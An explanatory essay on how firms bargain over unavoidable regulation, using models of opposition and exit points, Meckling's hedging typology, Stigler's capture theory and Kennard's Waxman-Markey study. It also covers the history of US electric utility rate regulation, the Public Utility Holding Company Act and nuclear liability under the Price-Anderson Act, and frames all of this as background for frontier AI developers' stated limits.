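# How industries respond to regulation they cannot avoid, and what frontier AI developers will accept

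## How firms weigh a rule they cannot escape

Regulation is the use of state power to get firms to do what they would not otherwise have done. Most firms encounter it in peripheral matters such as tax forms and fire exits. In a few industries it governs the main business, because everybody needs the product (electricity), the product can do great harm (nuclear power, cigarettes), or both (banking). Firms in these industries expect to be regulated unless they give up the activity or leave the market. Since they cannot otherwise avoid regulation, they bargain over which rules apply, how strict the rules are, and what they get in return.

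Frontier developers, the companies such as Anthropic, Google, OpenAI, Meta and xAI that train the most capable general AI models, now bargain over the same things. Laws in the European Union and some US states already bind them, and they often say publicly which further rules they could and could not accept. For half a century, economists and political scientists have studied how far to believe firms that make such statements, mostly in trucking, aluminum and health insurance.

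### What a government can ask for

Ogus (2002), in *Comparing Regulatory Systems*, separates "economic" regulation, which controls price and quality where a supplier has a monopoly, from "social" regulation, which covers health, safety, the environment and consumer protection. The main instruments follow, roughly in order of how much control they take away from the firm, from least to most.

| Instrument | What the firm has to do | What it still decides |
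|---|---|---|
| Disclosure | Publish or report certain facts | Nearly everything about the product |
| Audit | Let an outsider check its records or conduct | How to run the business, if it can show its work |
| Technical standards | Build or test the product in a set way, or reach a set result | What to sell and at what price |
| Capital requirements | Fund part of the business with shareholders' money, which absorbs losses first | Which risks to take with that funding |
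| Price control | Charge what the regulator allows | How to produce at that price |
| Licensing | Get permission before it starts, and keep it | How to operate within the license |
| Stop order | Suspend a release, a use or further development | Whatever the order leaves alone |
| Ban | End the activity | What to do instead |

The order is only rough, because a high enough capital requirement can end a line of lending just as a ban would, and a license that every applicant gets is a formality. Liability works alongside all of these. A court makes the firm pay after an accident, and the prospect of paying is supposed to make the firm careful in whatever way it finds cheapest, without instructions on how to do so. A legislature can cap the damages, and a firm may ask for a cap in exchange for accepting other rules.

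### The opposition point and the exit point

A firm facing a proposed rule can obey it, lobby against it, or leave. If the rule has strictness s, a firm that obeys earns profit π(s). A lobbying campaign costs L and has probability p of defeating the rule, which would restore the firm's profit to π(0). Leaving is worth V, which is what the firm could earn elsewhere or get for its assets, minus the cost of the move.

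A firm that fights, and obeys if it loses, can expect p × π(0) + (1 − p) × π(s) − L. A firm that obeys quietly gets π(s). Fighting is therefore the better choice when

p × [π(0) − π(s)] > L

and leaving is better than obeying when

V > π(s).

The opposition point is the lowest strictness at which the first inequality holds, and the exit point is the lowest at which the second holds. The two need not be close, because the opposition point depends on politics, through p and L, while the exit point depends on what the firm could do elsewhere.

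The gap between a firm's opposition point and its exit point can be wide. In an invented example, a firm earns $500 million a year with no rule and would earn $200 million abroad. Strictness runs from 0 to 100 and each step costs the firm $4 million, so its profit is π(s) = 500 − 4s. A campaign against the rule costs $20 million and has a one in four chance of success. The example covers a single year to leave out interest rates. The firm fights when 0.25 × 4s is more than 20, so its opposition point is 20. It leaves when 500 − 4s is less than 200, so its exit point is 75.

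Now suppose a legislature proposes a rule with a strictness of 50. If the firm obeys without fighting, it makes $300 million. If it fights, it makes an average of 0.25 × 500 + 0.75 × 300 − 20, or $330 million, so it fights. It loses three times out of four, and then it obeys, because $300 million at home is still more than $200 million abroad. At any strictness between 20 and 75, the firm will fight the rule but obey it if it loses.

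Suppose it also announces that a rule of 50 would force it to leave. The announcement costs almost nothing. If it frightens enough legislators to raise the chance of success from 25 to 40 percent, the value of fighting rises to $360 million. The firm therefore stands to gain $30 million by threatening to leave at 50, even though it would stay. It would make the same threat at 80, when it would actually leave, so listeners learn little from the threat about which case they face. A firm's stated limit, meaning what it says it could not live with, is therefore weak evidence of its actual limit, which only its later conduct shows. UBS's threat to leave Switzerland over capital rules is open to the same doubt.

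Broockman (2012) describes this move as withholding support to gain concessions. The paper, *The "Problem of Preferences"*, studies how business groups behaved when Congress created Medicare, the US health insurance program for older people, but its example of the move comes from politicians. In 2010, liberal Democrats in Congress threatened to vote against the Affordable Care Act, President Obama's health insurance law, unless it included a public insurance plan, even though they preferred the Act without one to no Act. The Act passed without the public plan.

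A firm's threat to leave is weak evidence that it would, but it is still some evidence. Legislators stop listening to a firm that bluffs often, and a threat is more credible when the firm has already bought land abroad than when it has only issued a press release. But by default, readers should take "we could not operate under this rule" to mean that the rule lies above the firm's opposition point. Judging whether it also lies above the exit point takes other evidence.

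### Opposing, hedging, supporting, staying out

Firms do not always fight rules that would hurt them or campaign for rules that would help them. Meckling (2015), in *Oppose, Support, or Hedge?*, sorts their behavior by whether the rule would help or hurt the firm and how much regulatory pressure the firm thinks it is under.

| | Low expected pressure | High expected pressure |
|---|---|---|
| The rule would hurt the firm | Opposition | Hedging |
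| The rule would help the firm | Non-participation | Support |

A hedging firm dislikes the rule but thinks that some rule is coming, so it supports a cheap version to keep out an expensive one. This behavior follows from the inequality for the opposition point. Suppose pressure on the invented firm rises, perhaps after an accident, until its chance of killing the rule drops to 5 percent. Fighting a rule of 50 now gains 0.05 × 200, or $10 million on average, for a campaign that costs $20 million. Outright opposition is no longer worth the money there or anywhere else on the scale. But a campaign for a milder rule of 30 might have an even chance, and would gain 0.5 × 80, or $40 million on average. So the firm comes out in favor of regulation at 30, although neither its costs nor its opinion of the rule has changed. Hedging could explain a change of position like OpenAI's on state AI laws,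 but so could a real change in what the company wants.

A firm that would gain from a rule has a reason to ask for it, but it may stay silent when the rule is unlikely to be adopted. Asking costs money and loses the firm allies, and the firm would probably get nothing in return.

Meckling developed the scheme by studying the making of the European Union's Emissions Trading Scheme, under which firms buy and sell permits to emit carbon dioxide, and he presents it in terms of probabilities and ideal types. The pressure variable is hard to use in practice because it refers to the pressure managers perceive, which an outsider usually has to infer from the same behavior his scheme is meant to explain.

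### Rules that firms want

The Chicago economist George Stigler gave the classic explanation of why a rule might help the firms that have to obey it. In *The theory of economic regulation*, Stigler (1971) wrote that regulation is generally "acquired by the industry and is designed and operated primarily for its benefit." Later writers call it capture when regulation is shaped to serve the firms it regulates.

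Stigler listed four things an industry might want from the state: cash, control over the entry of new rivals, measures against substitute products (butter producers would like to suppress margarine), and help with fixing prices. Control over entry avoids a drawback of cash subsidies, which an industry has to share with every newcomer they attract. The Civil Aeronautics Board, which licensed US airlines, had not allowed one new trunk airline since its creation in 1938. Ordinary voters put up little resistance to such arrangements because each voter loses too little to make learning about them worthwhile.

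Stigler's best-known test concerned the weight limits that every US state set for trucks in the early 1930s. Railroads were losing short-haul freight to trucks, so they had an interest in tight limits. Stigler found looser limits in states where farmers owned many trucks, where the average rail haul was long (so trucks competed less with trains), and where the roads were good. Texas and Louisiana protected the railroads more directly. They allowed a truck 14,000 pounds of cargo if it served one railroad station, but only 7,000 pounds if it served two or more and so competed with trains running between them.

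The regression is less convincing than the anecdote. Carrigan and Coglianese, in *George J. Stigler, "The Theory of Economic Regulation"*, point out that thinly populated states would have long rail hauls and fewer people for a heavy truck to endanger, so a regulator who cared only about the public could have produced the same pattern. They add that events soon counted against the strong form of the thesis. Within about a decade, the United States deregulated airlines and trucking, industries that had supposedly obtained regulation for their own benefit, and it had meanwhile imposed environmental and consumer rules that industry opposed. Stigler himself acknowledged that some regulation was simply a burden and that no large industry gets everything it wants.

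*Peltzman on Stigler on Regulation* (2022), a post on the blog Conversable Economist, summarizes the economist Sam Peltzman's view of Stigler's theory of regulation after fifty years. Peltzman argues that a rule can do good on balance and still favor large established firms, because they can bear its fixed costs more easily. For example, a big company can prove to the Food and Drug Administration that a new drug is safe and effective more easily than a small one can. The Dodd-Frank reforms of 2010 were meant to make banks safer, but their costs also led many small banks to close or sell.

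Dickinson (2026), in *Law Proofing the Future*, applies the argument to AI. He argues that technology-specific regulation has concentrated benefits and thinly spread costs, so companies such as Google and Facebook are likely to shape the rules meant to constrain them. He would rather leave AI to the general law of contract, fraud and negligence. This is a reasonable warning, but describing actual rules this way requires evidence, beyond the theory, that the large developers sought them.

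### Raising rivals' costs

A firm can profit from a regulation, even without regulatory capture, if the regulation burdens its competitors more. Economists call this raising rivals' costs. Kennard (2020), in *The Enemy of My Enemy*, models it and tests the model on US climate policy.

In the model two firms sell the same product and each chooses how much to produce. A rule of strictness r adds r/F to a firm's cost per unit, where F measures how well placed the firm is to adapt (newer plants, say, or a contract for clean power). Firm 1's profit comes out as

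(1/9) × [α + r × (1/F₂ − 2/F₁)]²

where α stands for the size of the market. Profit rises with strictness only if the inner bracket is positive, which requires F₁ to be more than twice F₂. The rule does two things to the better-placed firm: it raises that firm's own costs, and it shifts customers to it from the other firm. The shift outweighs the cost only when the gap between the firms is large. With α at 100, r at 10, F₁ at 4 and F₂ at 1, the rule costs firm 1 an extra 2.5 per unit and still lifts its profit from about 1,111 to 1,225. Cut F₁ to 1.5 and firm 1 remains the better placed of the two, but its profit falls to about 1,038. A modest advantage leaves a firm opposed.

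The test case is the American Clean Energy and Security Act, or Waxman-Markey bill, which would have capped US greenhouse gas emissions and let firms trade permits under the cap. The House of Representatives passed it in June 2009, but the Senate never did. Firms in the same industry split over it. BP belonged to the US Climate Action Partnership, a business group whose draft became the model for the bill, while its competitor ExxonMobil was still denying that climate change was a threat. The aluminum producer Alcoa was a founding member of the same group and lobbied loudly for the bill, even though energy made up about a fifth of the cost of smelting and foreign smelters would have escaped the cap. Long-term contracts supplied hydroelectric power for nearly 70 percent of Alcoa's smelting. Its competitor Noranda had a single smelter, in Missouri, and a contract to buy power from a utility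 that burned almost nothing but coal. Noranda lobbied against the bill and threatened to move to Mexico if it became law.

To see whether the pattern held more widely, Kennard collected data on 8,216 publicly traded US firms in 276 industries. She counted a firm as a supporter if it disclosed lobbying and publicly backed the bill. She estimated how hard the bill would hit each firm's competitors from the share of them in zip codes with coal reserves or, as a second measure, in zip codes that relied heavily on coal for electricity. Because of missing data, the regressions covered only 2,722 firms for the reserves measure and 531 for the reliance measure. On either measure, a firm whose rivals were one standard deviation more exposed than average was about 70 percent more likely to lobby in favor.

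Only 0.8 percent of firms lobbied for the bill, so the 70 percent increase raises the chance to roughly 1.4 percent. At the base rate, a sample of 2,722 would contain about 22 supporters. Kennard calls the estimates correlational. A firm's own location in coal country made no significant difference, which she takes to mean that relative costs matter more than absolute ones. It might also mean that a zip code is a poor guide to a firm's own costs. Still, hedging alone would not explain the result, because a firm that backs a mild rule to avoid a harsh one has no particular reason to do so more often when its competitors burn coal.

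### Obeying the purpose or only the wording

Firms can obey a rule more or less fully. A law might require an outside audit before a product goes on sale, so that somebody independent catches dangerous faults. One firm gives the auditor three months and access to its engineers. Another picks the auditor itself, allows two days and hands over a folder of documents. Both firms have complied with the wording of the law, but the second has done little to serve the law's purpose.

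Ogus quotes the economist Charles Schultze, who in 1977 described regulation as a race in which firms find loopholes, regulators close them, and the volume of rules keeps growing. Drafting style affects this race. Ogus notes that English-speaking countries tend to write long, precise statutes, while continental European countries use general language and leave more to interpretation. Firms can work out exactly how little a precise rule requires, whereas a general rule is harder to dodge but leaves even a willing firm unsure whether it has done enough.

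The distinction also affects how to interpret a firm's limits. If the invented firm can satisfy the wording for half the cost of satisfying the purpose, each step of strictness costs it $2 million instead of $4 million. Its opposition point moves from 20 to 40, and its exit point rises above the top of the scale. It will not exit under a rule with a nominal strictness of 80, though it would have if anyone had enforced the rule's purpose. A firm that calmly accepts a strict-looking rule may have a high limit, or it may have found a cheaper way to satisfy the wording.

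### Sincere, strategic or both

A firm may publicly support a rule for at least two reasons. It may want the rule, because it gains directly or because its rivals lose more. Or it may dislike the rule and be hedging. Its speeches, coalition memberships and donations look the same either way, and one firm can have both motives.

Business groups opposed government health insurance for the old throughout the debate over Medicare, as Broockman found from committee minutes, private papers and recordings of President Johnson's telephone calls. One letter, read alone, suggests otherwise. In February 1965 a representative of the National Association of Manufacturers wrote that industry could strongly support a Republican plan for voluntary medical insurance for the old, most of which survives today as Part B of Medicare. By then, the election of November 1964 had given Johnson's party so many seats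 that some version of the program was sure to pass, and the Republican plan was supposed to replace the president's bill. The American Medical Association spent nearly $1 million advertising a third plan, for the poor only, with the same aim. Then Wilbur Mills, who chaired the House committee in charge, combined all three into one bill, so the plans opponents had backed as substitutes expanded the program instead.

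Historians test a firm's support for a rule by tracking what the firm says as circumstances change. If its position shifts with the rule's chances of passing while its costs stay the same, the support is probably strategic. Peter Swenson, a political scientist on the other side of this dispute, replies that employers have also backed welfare programs in private letters and meetings, where they had less reason to pretend. That is a fair reply where such records exist, but they often surface only decades later.

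Oil companies' support for a carbon tax is harder to interpret. In 2017 ExxonMobil, ConocoPhillips, BP and Shell helped found the Climate Leadership Council, which campaigned for a US carbon tax starting at $40 a ton. *Big Oil and Climate Regulation* (2020) argues that their support was sincere. The Trump administration was repealing climate rules, so the companies had little federal regulation to hedge against, and a moderate carbon price would push power stations from coal to natural gas, which the companies were selling in growing amounts. But the council's plan would also have displaced federal regulation of carbon from power stations and factories, and until 2019 it included a waiver to protect the companies from lawsuits over past emissions, at a time when US cities were filing such suits. The prospect of higher gas sales is consistent with sincere support, but the waiver looks like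 a hedge against the courts, and the companies may have wanted both.

Share prices are better evidence than firms' statements of who gains from a rule, because investors have money at stake and no reason to impress legislators. Kennard found that after the House passed the Waxman-Markey bill, manufacturers' shares on average did worse than expected given the market's movement. In many industries, though, a minority of firms did better than expected, as one would expect if the bill had winners. A firm's behavior once the pressure lifts is also telling. A firm that supported the rule only as a hedge should drift back toward opposition, while one that gains from the rule should defend it.

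A firm's conduct after a rule takes effect is even better evidence of what it wants. The utility Xcel Energy opposed a renewable energy requirement that Colorado voters approved in 2004. It then discovered that the requirement hurt its biggest competitors, who ran older gas plants, far more than it hurt Xcel, and in 2007 it joined the campaign for a stricter one. Xcel's opposition had been sincere and so, as far as anyone can tell, was its support, because the rule had changed the company's interests. Meckling and his co-authors describe a similar effect in federal systems, where state rules that force firms to absorb a cost can change what those firms want from national law.

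The evidence on exit points is thinner, because it can come only from rules that take effect. The rule Noranda faced never did, so nobody knows whether the company would have moved to Mexico. Its dependence on coal power made the threat more believable than most, but with only one smelter, it also had strong reason to exaggerate. When a rule takes effect and the firm stays, that shows only that its exit point is somewhere above the rule as enforced. How far above remains unknown until a stricter rule takes effect or the firm leaves.

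## Electric utilities: accepting price control in exchange for a monopoly

An electricity company can hardly threaten to leave, because it cannot take its power stations, poles and wires with it. Once it has built them, it will tolerate a great deal before abandoning them, which also makes it easy to exploit. Samuel Insull, who ran the Chicago Edison Company, wanted protection for this kind of investment. In June 1898 he told the National Electric Light Association, the industry's trade body, that the way to get it was to accept government control of prices.

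### Insull's offer

To sell electricity, a company needed a franchise, a city's permission to run wires along its streets for a fixed number of years. Cities often gave franchises to several companies at once. In Chicago, some 45 firms had the legal right to sell electricity in 1907 (Bradley 1996, *The Origins of Political Electricity*).

Insull argued that this competition eventually made electricity more expensive. In the speech, which the free-market energy blog MasterResource reprints, he said that "acute competition necessarily frightens the investor," so companies had to borrow at high rates. The rivals would eventually merge, leaving the merged company with duplicate equipment and high-interest debt. Customers would pay for both, he said, because interest was by far the largest part of the cost of electricity. He argued that a company with a territory to itself could borrow cheaply.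 In return for the monopoly, public bodies would fix its prices at "cost plus a reasonable profit."

Insull also worried about city ownership. Local governments owned 728 electricity systems by 1900 and 1,534 by 1910, although most were in small towns. Insull used the prospect of city ownership to frighten his colleagues, but he said he would prefer it to competing franchises if state regulation failed.

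McDonald (1958) writes that Insull shocked his contemporaries by insisting on public regulation, and most electricity executives at first opposed him. They changed their position in 1907, when a committee that Insull led warned that the public would demand city ownership if utilities were not regulated. Their trade association adopted the committee's report. Insull wanted regulation, but many of the members who voted with him accepted it as a lesser evil that would guard against city ownership.

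New York and Wisconsin created strong commissions that year. The economist John Commons, who had worked with Insull on another report in favor of regulation, drafted the Wisconsin law, and other states copied it. The law made existing franchises open-ended, required newcomers to get a certificate before entering the market, and gave the commission power over prices, service and the issue of securities. Ten more commissions followed in 1913 alone, and by 1915 there were 33.

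Insull's economic case was that electricity was a natural monopoly, a market that one firm can supply more cheaply than several. Bradley, who favors deregulation, objects that a true natural monopolist could undercut its rivals and would not need a law to keep them out. That overlooks the harm a newcomer can do even if it fails. Someone once set up a dummy company in Chicago just to make Insull buy its franchise. Technology was also strengthening Insull's case. *Capture or contract?* (Lyon and Wilson, 2012) uses census figures to show that by 1917 a plant of efficient size could supply about a third of the population of an average state. But Bradley is right that customers were doing well before most commissions existed. The average US price fell from 3.36 cents per kilowatt-hour in 1902 to 2.48 cents in 1912.

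### How a commission sets the price

"Cost plus a reasonable profit" became a formula, known as rate-of-return regulation. A commission works out how much revenue a utility may collect in a year:

allowed revenue = operating cost + depreciation + taxes + (allowed return × capital invested)

Capital invested means what the company has spent on plant and equipment, minus the depreciation it has charged to customers. The allowed return is an average of the interest on the company's debt and a profit on its shareholders' money.

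Take an invented utility with $1 billion of capital invested. Its fuel, wages and other operating costs are $250 million a year, depreciation is $40 million and taxes are $30 million. The commission allows a return of 8 percent. In millions of dollars, the utility may collect

250 + 40 + 30 + (0.08 × 1,000) = 400.

If the company expects to sell 4 billion kilowatt-hours, the price is 10 cents each. The company recovers its operating costs but earns no profit on them. All its profit comes from the last term.

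Utilities therefore view costly rules differently from most firms. A manufacturer that must buy pollution equipment may lose money on it, but a utility can add the equipment to its capital and earn a return on it. In 2010 the Edison Electric Institute, the successor to Insull's association, supported a Senate bill to cap carbon emissions. MasterResource attributes this support to the utilities' ability to pass on the costs, though the bill also offered them sweeteners. When customers pay for a rule, its strictness hardly affects profit, so the opposition point is high. The same was true of many of the power plants that had to obey the sulphur rules.

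### Why a utility may build too much

Suppose that investors would be content with 6 percent, so that the allowed 8 percent is generous. If r is the return investors need, s the allowed return and K the capital invested, the owners' gain beyond what they need is

(s − r) × K

or $20 million a year for the invented utility. The commission fixes s and the financial markets fix r, so the company can increase its gain only by increasing K.

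Now somebody offers the utility $100 million of equipment that would save $7 million of fuel a year and last 25 years. Financing it at 6 percent costs $6 million in the first year and depreciation is another $4 million, so the equipment costs $10 million to save $7 million. An unregulated firm would refuse. But the commission adds $8 million of return and $4 million of depreciation to allowed revenue and takes off the $7 million of fuel. Customers pay $5 million more, of which investors gain $2 million and $3 million is waste. (This leaves out taxes and assumes that customers buy as much as before.)

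The economists Harvey Averch and Leland Johnson published the general version of this argument in 1962. In their model, a firm whose allowed return exceeds its cost of capital uses too much capital and too little labor and fuel for its output. If the allowed return is below the cost of capital, each new plant loses money for the owners, so the incentive reverses.

Lyon and Wilson point out that when the commission raises the allowed return in the model, the firm invests less, because it can then charge closer to the full monopoly price. Customers buy less electricity, so the firm needs less plant to make it. The waste lies in the mix of capital and other inputs.

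Tests on US power companies in the 1970s gave conflicting results. Léon Courville in 1974 and Craig Petersen in 1975 found signs of excess capital, while William Boyes in 1976 found none. The effect may be weak partly because commissions usually leave prices unchanged until the company or its customers ask for a review. The invented utility would lose $3 million a year on its wasteful equipment until the review, then gain $2 million a year. A company that expects a long wait therefore has good reason not to buy the equipment.

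Commissions can also refuse to let a utility charge customers for spending they consider wasteful. In the 1980s, some commissions did this with spending on new nuclear plants, and other nuclear plant owners in the same states then invested less, according to earlier work that Lyon and Wilson cite.

### Who gained from state regulation

Insull promised cheap capital and low prices. Stigler and Claire Friedland's 1962 study, which began the statistical work on regulation, found that utilities under state commissions behaved much like those without them. Friedland later discovered that the study had understated the effect on prices by a factor of about ten, although the corrected effect was still only marginally significant. Contracts with cities also restricted the "unregulated" utilities in the comparison.

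Jarrell (1978), in *Demand for state regulation of the electric utility industry*, found that the first states to adopt regulation were those where utilities had lower prices and profits. In 1912, before regulation took effect there, utilities in these states charged 46 percent less than those in states that adopted it later. Their gross profits were 38 percent lower and their output was 23 percent higher. If legislators had wanted to protect customers from monopolies, they should have started where prices and profits were high. By 1917, under regulation, prices and profits in the early states had risen and output had fallen. Jarrell concluded that regulation had rescued the companies from competition, which would make it a case of regulatory capture.

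The price rise is uncertain. Lyon and Wilson describe Jarrell's result as showing that prices fell more slowly in the early states than elsewhere, which fits better with the one-fifth drop in the national average between 1912 and 1917. States that started with very low prices also had less room to cut them. This problem does not affect Jarrell's finding about which states regulated first.

A rival explanation is that state regulation protected electric companies from cities. A power station cannot be moved, so once a company had built one, a city could force the price down, or threaten to license a competitor unless it got a bribe, and the company would keep running as long as it covered its fuel and wages. Many states let cities set prices as they liked when a franchise expired. Troesken (2006), in *Regime Change and Corruption*, describes city regulation as burdensome by the early twentieth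 century. If fear of city politicians held investors back, a state commission that allowed higher prices might still have helped customers by getting more power stations built. Neufeld (2008), in *Corruption, Quasi-Rents, and the Regulation of Electric Utilities*, finds that the timing of adoption fits this account better than a grab for monopoly profits. States with more generating capacity per person, where cities had more to extract, adopted state regulation earlier.

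Both explanations allow for higher prices, so Lyon and Wilson looked at investment instead. Companies should have built more if regulation protected them from city politicians, and less if it let them charge monopoly prices. Lyon and Wilson used census data for every fifth year from 1902 to 1937 to compare each state before and after regulation, controlling for urban growth, manufacturing and existing capacity. Privately owned capacity grew by about 120 percent per five years in states without state regulation, and regulation lowered that rate by 46 percentage points.

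The estimate is weak. It barely passes a lenient test of significance, and a simpler version without the before-and-after comparison shows almost no effect. The drop is clearest in fast-growing states. Lyon and Wilson calculate that the average regulated state would have had 75 percent more capacity in 1937 without state regulation, but a five-year estimate is weak support for such a large figure. Still, none of their results shows the building boom we would expect if Insull's argument were right. Neufeld could be right about why states adopted regulation even if it then failed to bring the investment.

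The companies were not always happy with regulation either. Insull boasted in 1917 that commissions around the country had approved about 90 percent of requests for price increases, but two years later he complained that regulation in Illinois was in crisis. By the 1990s customers were complaining too. White (1996) describes regulated prices that were increasingly above what people expected a competitive market to charge, which led some states to consider letting competitors back in.

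### The rule the industry would not accept

The companies that accepted price control fought hard to keep their corporate structure. By 1930 most private utilities belonged to holding companies, firms that exist to own shares in other firms. Owners stacked these companies in layers, so whoever controlled the top one controlled all those below it, including the utilities. Most of the money came from lenders and nonvoting shareholders. According to a 1995 staff report by the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), five such systems were controlled in 1931 through common stock worth less than 1 percent of their assets. Sixteen systems generated three quarters of all privately produced electricity.

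State commissions controlled the utilities' prices but could not regulate a parent holding company in another state. Some parents sold their own utilities engineering and management services at 50 to over 300 percent above cost. A utility could count the bill as an operating cost and ask customers to pay it, so the parent made a profit the formula was supposed to prevent. Heavy borrowing then caused 53 holding companies to collapse between 1929 and 1936.

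In February 1935 President Roosevelt's allies introduced the Public Utility Holding Company Act. The bill required holding companies to register with the SEC and would have let the SEC, from 1938, abolish any that controlled more than one connected regional system. Opponents called this second clause the "death sentence." Wendell Willkie, president of the holding company Commonwealth & Southern, told Congress he could support everything in the bill except that clause, as John Riggs recounts on HistoryNet. Some of his colleagues thought he had conceded too much.

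By the end of June, the industry's campaign had brought Congress more than 800,000 letters and telegrams against the bill, according to *New Deal Mass Surveillance* (Beito, 2018). The clause survived in the Senate by one vote, but a committee took it out in the House, where only 146 members voted to restore it.

Then a congressman noticed that he had received over 800 telegrams from Warren, a small town in Pennsylvania, many signed with names that began with the same few letters. Senator Hugo Black, who was leading an inquiry into the lobbying, called the local telegraph manager as a witness. The manager testified that a utility representative had written the messages, added names from the city directory to 1,300 of them and paid for them, the United Press Association's *Utility Companies* reported at the time. The representative worked for Associated Gas & Electric, whose head, Howard Hopson,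 spent $1 million fighting the bill, according to *Time*.

It is hard to say how much of the campaign was fake. The U.S. Senate's *Hugo Black Lobby Investigation* repeats Black's finding that private citizens had paid for only three of some 15,000 telegrams. But people can mean what their telegrams say even if a company pays for them, and 15,000 is under 2 percent of the 800,000 messages. Willkie said that the forgeries were a tiny share of the protests, and he may well have been right. Black's own methods were heavy-handed too. His staff searched millions of private telegrams, many from people who had nothing to do with utilities.

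The scandal helped Roosevelt reach a compromise. A holding company could keep an additional system only if that system could not survive alone, and a utility could have at most two layers of holding companies above it. This still meant breaking up most of the large groups, including Willkie's. Roosevelt signed the Act in August 1935.

Many holding companies refused to register and sued. In March 1938 the Supreme Court upheld the registration requirement, and within hours Willkie announced that Commonwealth & Southern would comply. The companies kept resisting the break-up until the Court upheld it too in 1946. Between 1938 and 1950 they had to dispose of 759 subsidiaries, and by 1958 only 18 registered interstate holding companies remained.

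Georgia Power, one of Willkie's utilities, had warned in its newsletter that the bill would mean "slow death for the operating companies." That prediction was wrong. The industry remained largely private, and residential prices fell by about 40 percent in real terms between 1933 and 1942. The Act probably did little to cause the price drop, since the SEC did not tell Commonwealth & Southern that it was in violation until 1940, and private utilities were competing with cheap power from federal dams. The limits on holding companies lasted until Congress repealed the Act in 2005, as the Congressional Research Service's *The Repeal of the Public Utility Holding Company Act of 1935* (2006) explains.

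### Living with the regulator

Utilities today often argue with their commissions. *Corporate Political Strategy in Contested Regulatory Environments* (Fremeth, Holburn and Vanden Bergh, 2016) studied 183 US electric utilities from 1999 to 2010. In about a quarter of its monthly observations, the utility was in a formal price review. Consumer advocates, factories, cities and environmental groups can take part in these reviews, question the company's witnesses and bring their own experts. The average review had about seven such participants, most of them opposed to the company. Commonwealth Edison, the successor to Insull's company, faced up to 60.

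In most states the governor appoints the commissioners who set the price, and the state senate approves them. Fremeth and his colleagues found that a utility gave more to state politicians when more opponents had turned up at its latest review. Having six more opponents was associated with a 27 percent rise in donations from the utility's executives and political committee, or about $8,500 a year. The link was stronger when commissioners were inexperienced or close to reappointment.

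The correlation was also stronger before mergers, which need the commission's approval and give opponents a chance to demand price cuts or job guarantees. In the year before a utility announced a merger, each additional opponent was associated with over $200 a month in extra donations, about twice the usual amount. During that year, the company knew about the merger but the public did not. These are correlations, and the sums are small for companies of this size. The study also does not test whether the donations changed any commission's decision.

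Much of the bargaining is over the shareholders' part of the allowed return. In 2025 Florida Power & Light asked its commission for 11.9 percent, then settled at 10.95 percent with a group made up largely of big customers. The commission approved the deal in November over the objections of the state office that represents the public. The settlement allowed the company $9.5 million a year less than it had requested on every $1 billion of shareholders' money, but the return was still higher than its previous 10.8 percent.

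## Nuclear power: limited liability and inspection by peers

When US utilities began planning nuclear power stations in the 1950s, they needed federal permission in addition to being under state price control. The federal government had owned every reactor until the Atomic Energy Act of 1954 let private companies build them if the Atomic Energy Commission (AEC) granted a construction permit and later an operating license. Companies accepted the licenses with little objection, but many told Congress that they would not build while a single accident could bankrupt them.

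### Licenses and damages

There would have been no private nuclear industry without licenses, and the AEC kept them from being burdensome. Its job was both to promote nuclear power and to regulate it. In February 1955 its general manager, Kenneth Nichols, told the commissioners that the idea was "to get into the licensee's business as little as possible." AEC staff met applicants privately to sort out problems before they applied, and a company could start building before it had answered every safety question. Industry advisers did oppose one kind of license, for the workers who ran the controls, but Congress had insisted on it.

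The companies worried far more about damages. In 1954 Francis McCune, who ran General Electric's atomic business, told Congress that an accident could do more harm than any contractor or insurance company could pay for. Insurers formed pools to share the risk and offered about $60 million of cover per plant, four times as much as any other American industry had ever been able to buy. That was still too little. The AEC estimated that a reactor as large as the Dresden station, which General Electric was building near Chicago, could do between $180 million and $900 million of property damage if it released all its radioactive material.

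The insurers wanted strict licensing. A group of insurance executives who studied reactors for the AEC in 1955 told the commission that stringent safety standards were "absolutely necessary" for reactors to become insurable. So licensing also helped the companies with their biggest concern, which was getting insurance.

### The Price-Anderson Act

In 1957 Congress passed the Price-Anderson Act, which required a nuclear plant's operator to buy $60 million of private insurance and committed the government to paying the next $500 million of damages. No one, including the operator and its suppliers, would owe anything beyond that $560 million. If damages were higher, victims would have to ask Congress for more.

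James Ramey, staff director of the congressional committee in charge, suggested the $500 million without any calculation, because it was halfway between zero and a billion. The AEC had wanted the government to cover damages without limit, which would have protected the companies just as well and paid the victims in full. Anderson thought that colleagues who worried about the budget would never vote for unlimited coverage. The companies needed somebody else to pay, but the limit on what victims could collect was a concession to Congress.

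In 1975 Congress began to replace the government's share with the industry's own money. Owners of large reactors now insure one another, on terms described in the Congressional Research Service's *Price-Anderson Act* (2025). After an accident, the plant's own insurance pays the first $500 million. The owners of all 95 reactors in the pool then pay equal shares of the rest, up to about $158 million per reactor and no more than $24.7 million per reactor in any one year. If that is not enough, they can owe a 5 percent surcharge.

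Suppose an accident does $5 billion of damage to the public. The plant's insurer pays $500 million, which leaves $4.5 billion, or $47.4 million for each of the 95 reactors. The annual limit spreads the payments over two years. A company with ten reactors would pay $474 million in all, even if the accident happened at another company's plant.

| Who pays after an accident at a large reactor | 1957 | 2025 |
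|---|---|---|
| The plant's private insurance | $60 million | $500 million |
| All reactor owners together | Nothing | About $15.8 billion |
| The federal government | $500 million | Nothing |
| Cap on total liability | $560 million | About $16.3 billion |

Adjusted for inflation, the cap is roughly two and a half times what it was in 1957. The industry's money passed the original $560 million in November 1982, when the Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which had taken over licensing from the AEC, licensed the 80th large reactor. *The Price-Anderson Act* (Arceneaux, Archibald and colleagues, 2021), a report written for the NRC, says that this effectively ended the government's obligation for large reactors. The private insurance is cheap, with an average premium of about $1.5 million per site in 2025, according to the NRC's *Backgrounder on Nuclear Insurance and Disaster Relief*. In 2024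 Congress extended the system by 40 years to cover any reactor licensed before the end of 2065.

### Whether the companies would have walked away

If the testimony is taken at face value, the industry would have left nuclear power rather than accept unlimited liability. McCune told Congress that without a law he would have to recommend halting work on Dresden. Charles Weaver of Westinghouse said his company would be unable to go ahead with a test reactor in Pennsylvania. *Carolina Environmental Study Group, Inc. v. United States Atomic Energy Commission* (McMillan, 1977), a federal court ruling on the Act, quotes many more such warnings.

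But some companies took a harder line once a law looked likely. In 1955 Hudson Searing, president of Consolidated Edison, said that the lack of insurance would not stop his company's reactor, because the company was large and the insurers had several years to find an answer. Detroit Edison and Westinghouse were also willing to wait. In March 1956, about two weeks after Price introduced a bill to make the government pay, Searing said that he would build the reactor but not put fuel in it until somebody solved the insurance problem. The hazard had not changed, so he may have been bargaining, though by then he also knew better how little the insurers would cover. Congress passed the Act before any large private reactor was ready to run, so nobody found out whether he or McCune meant it.

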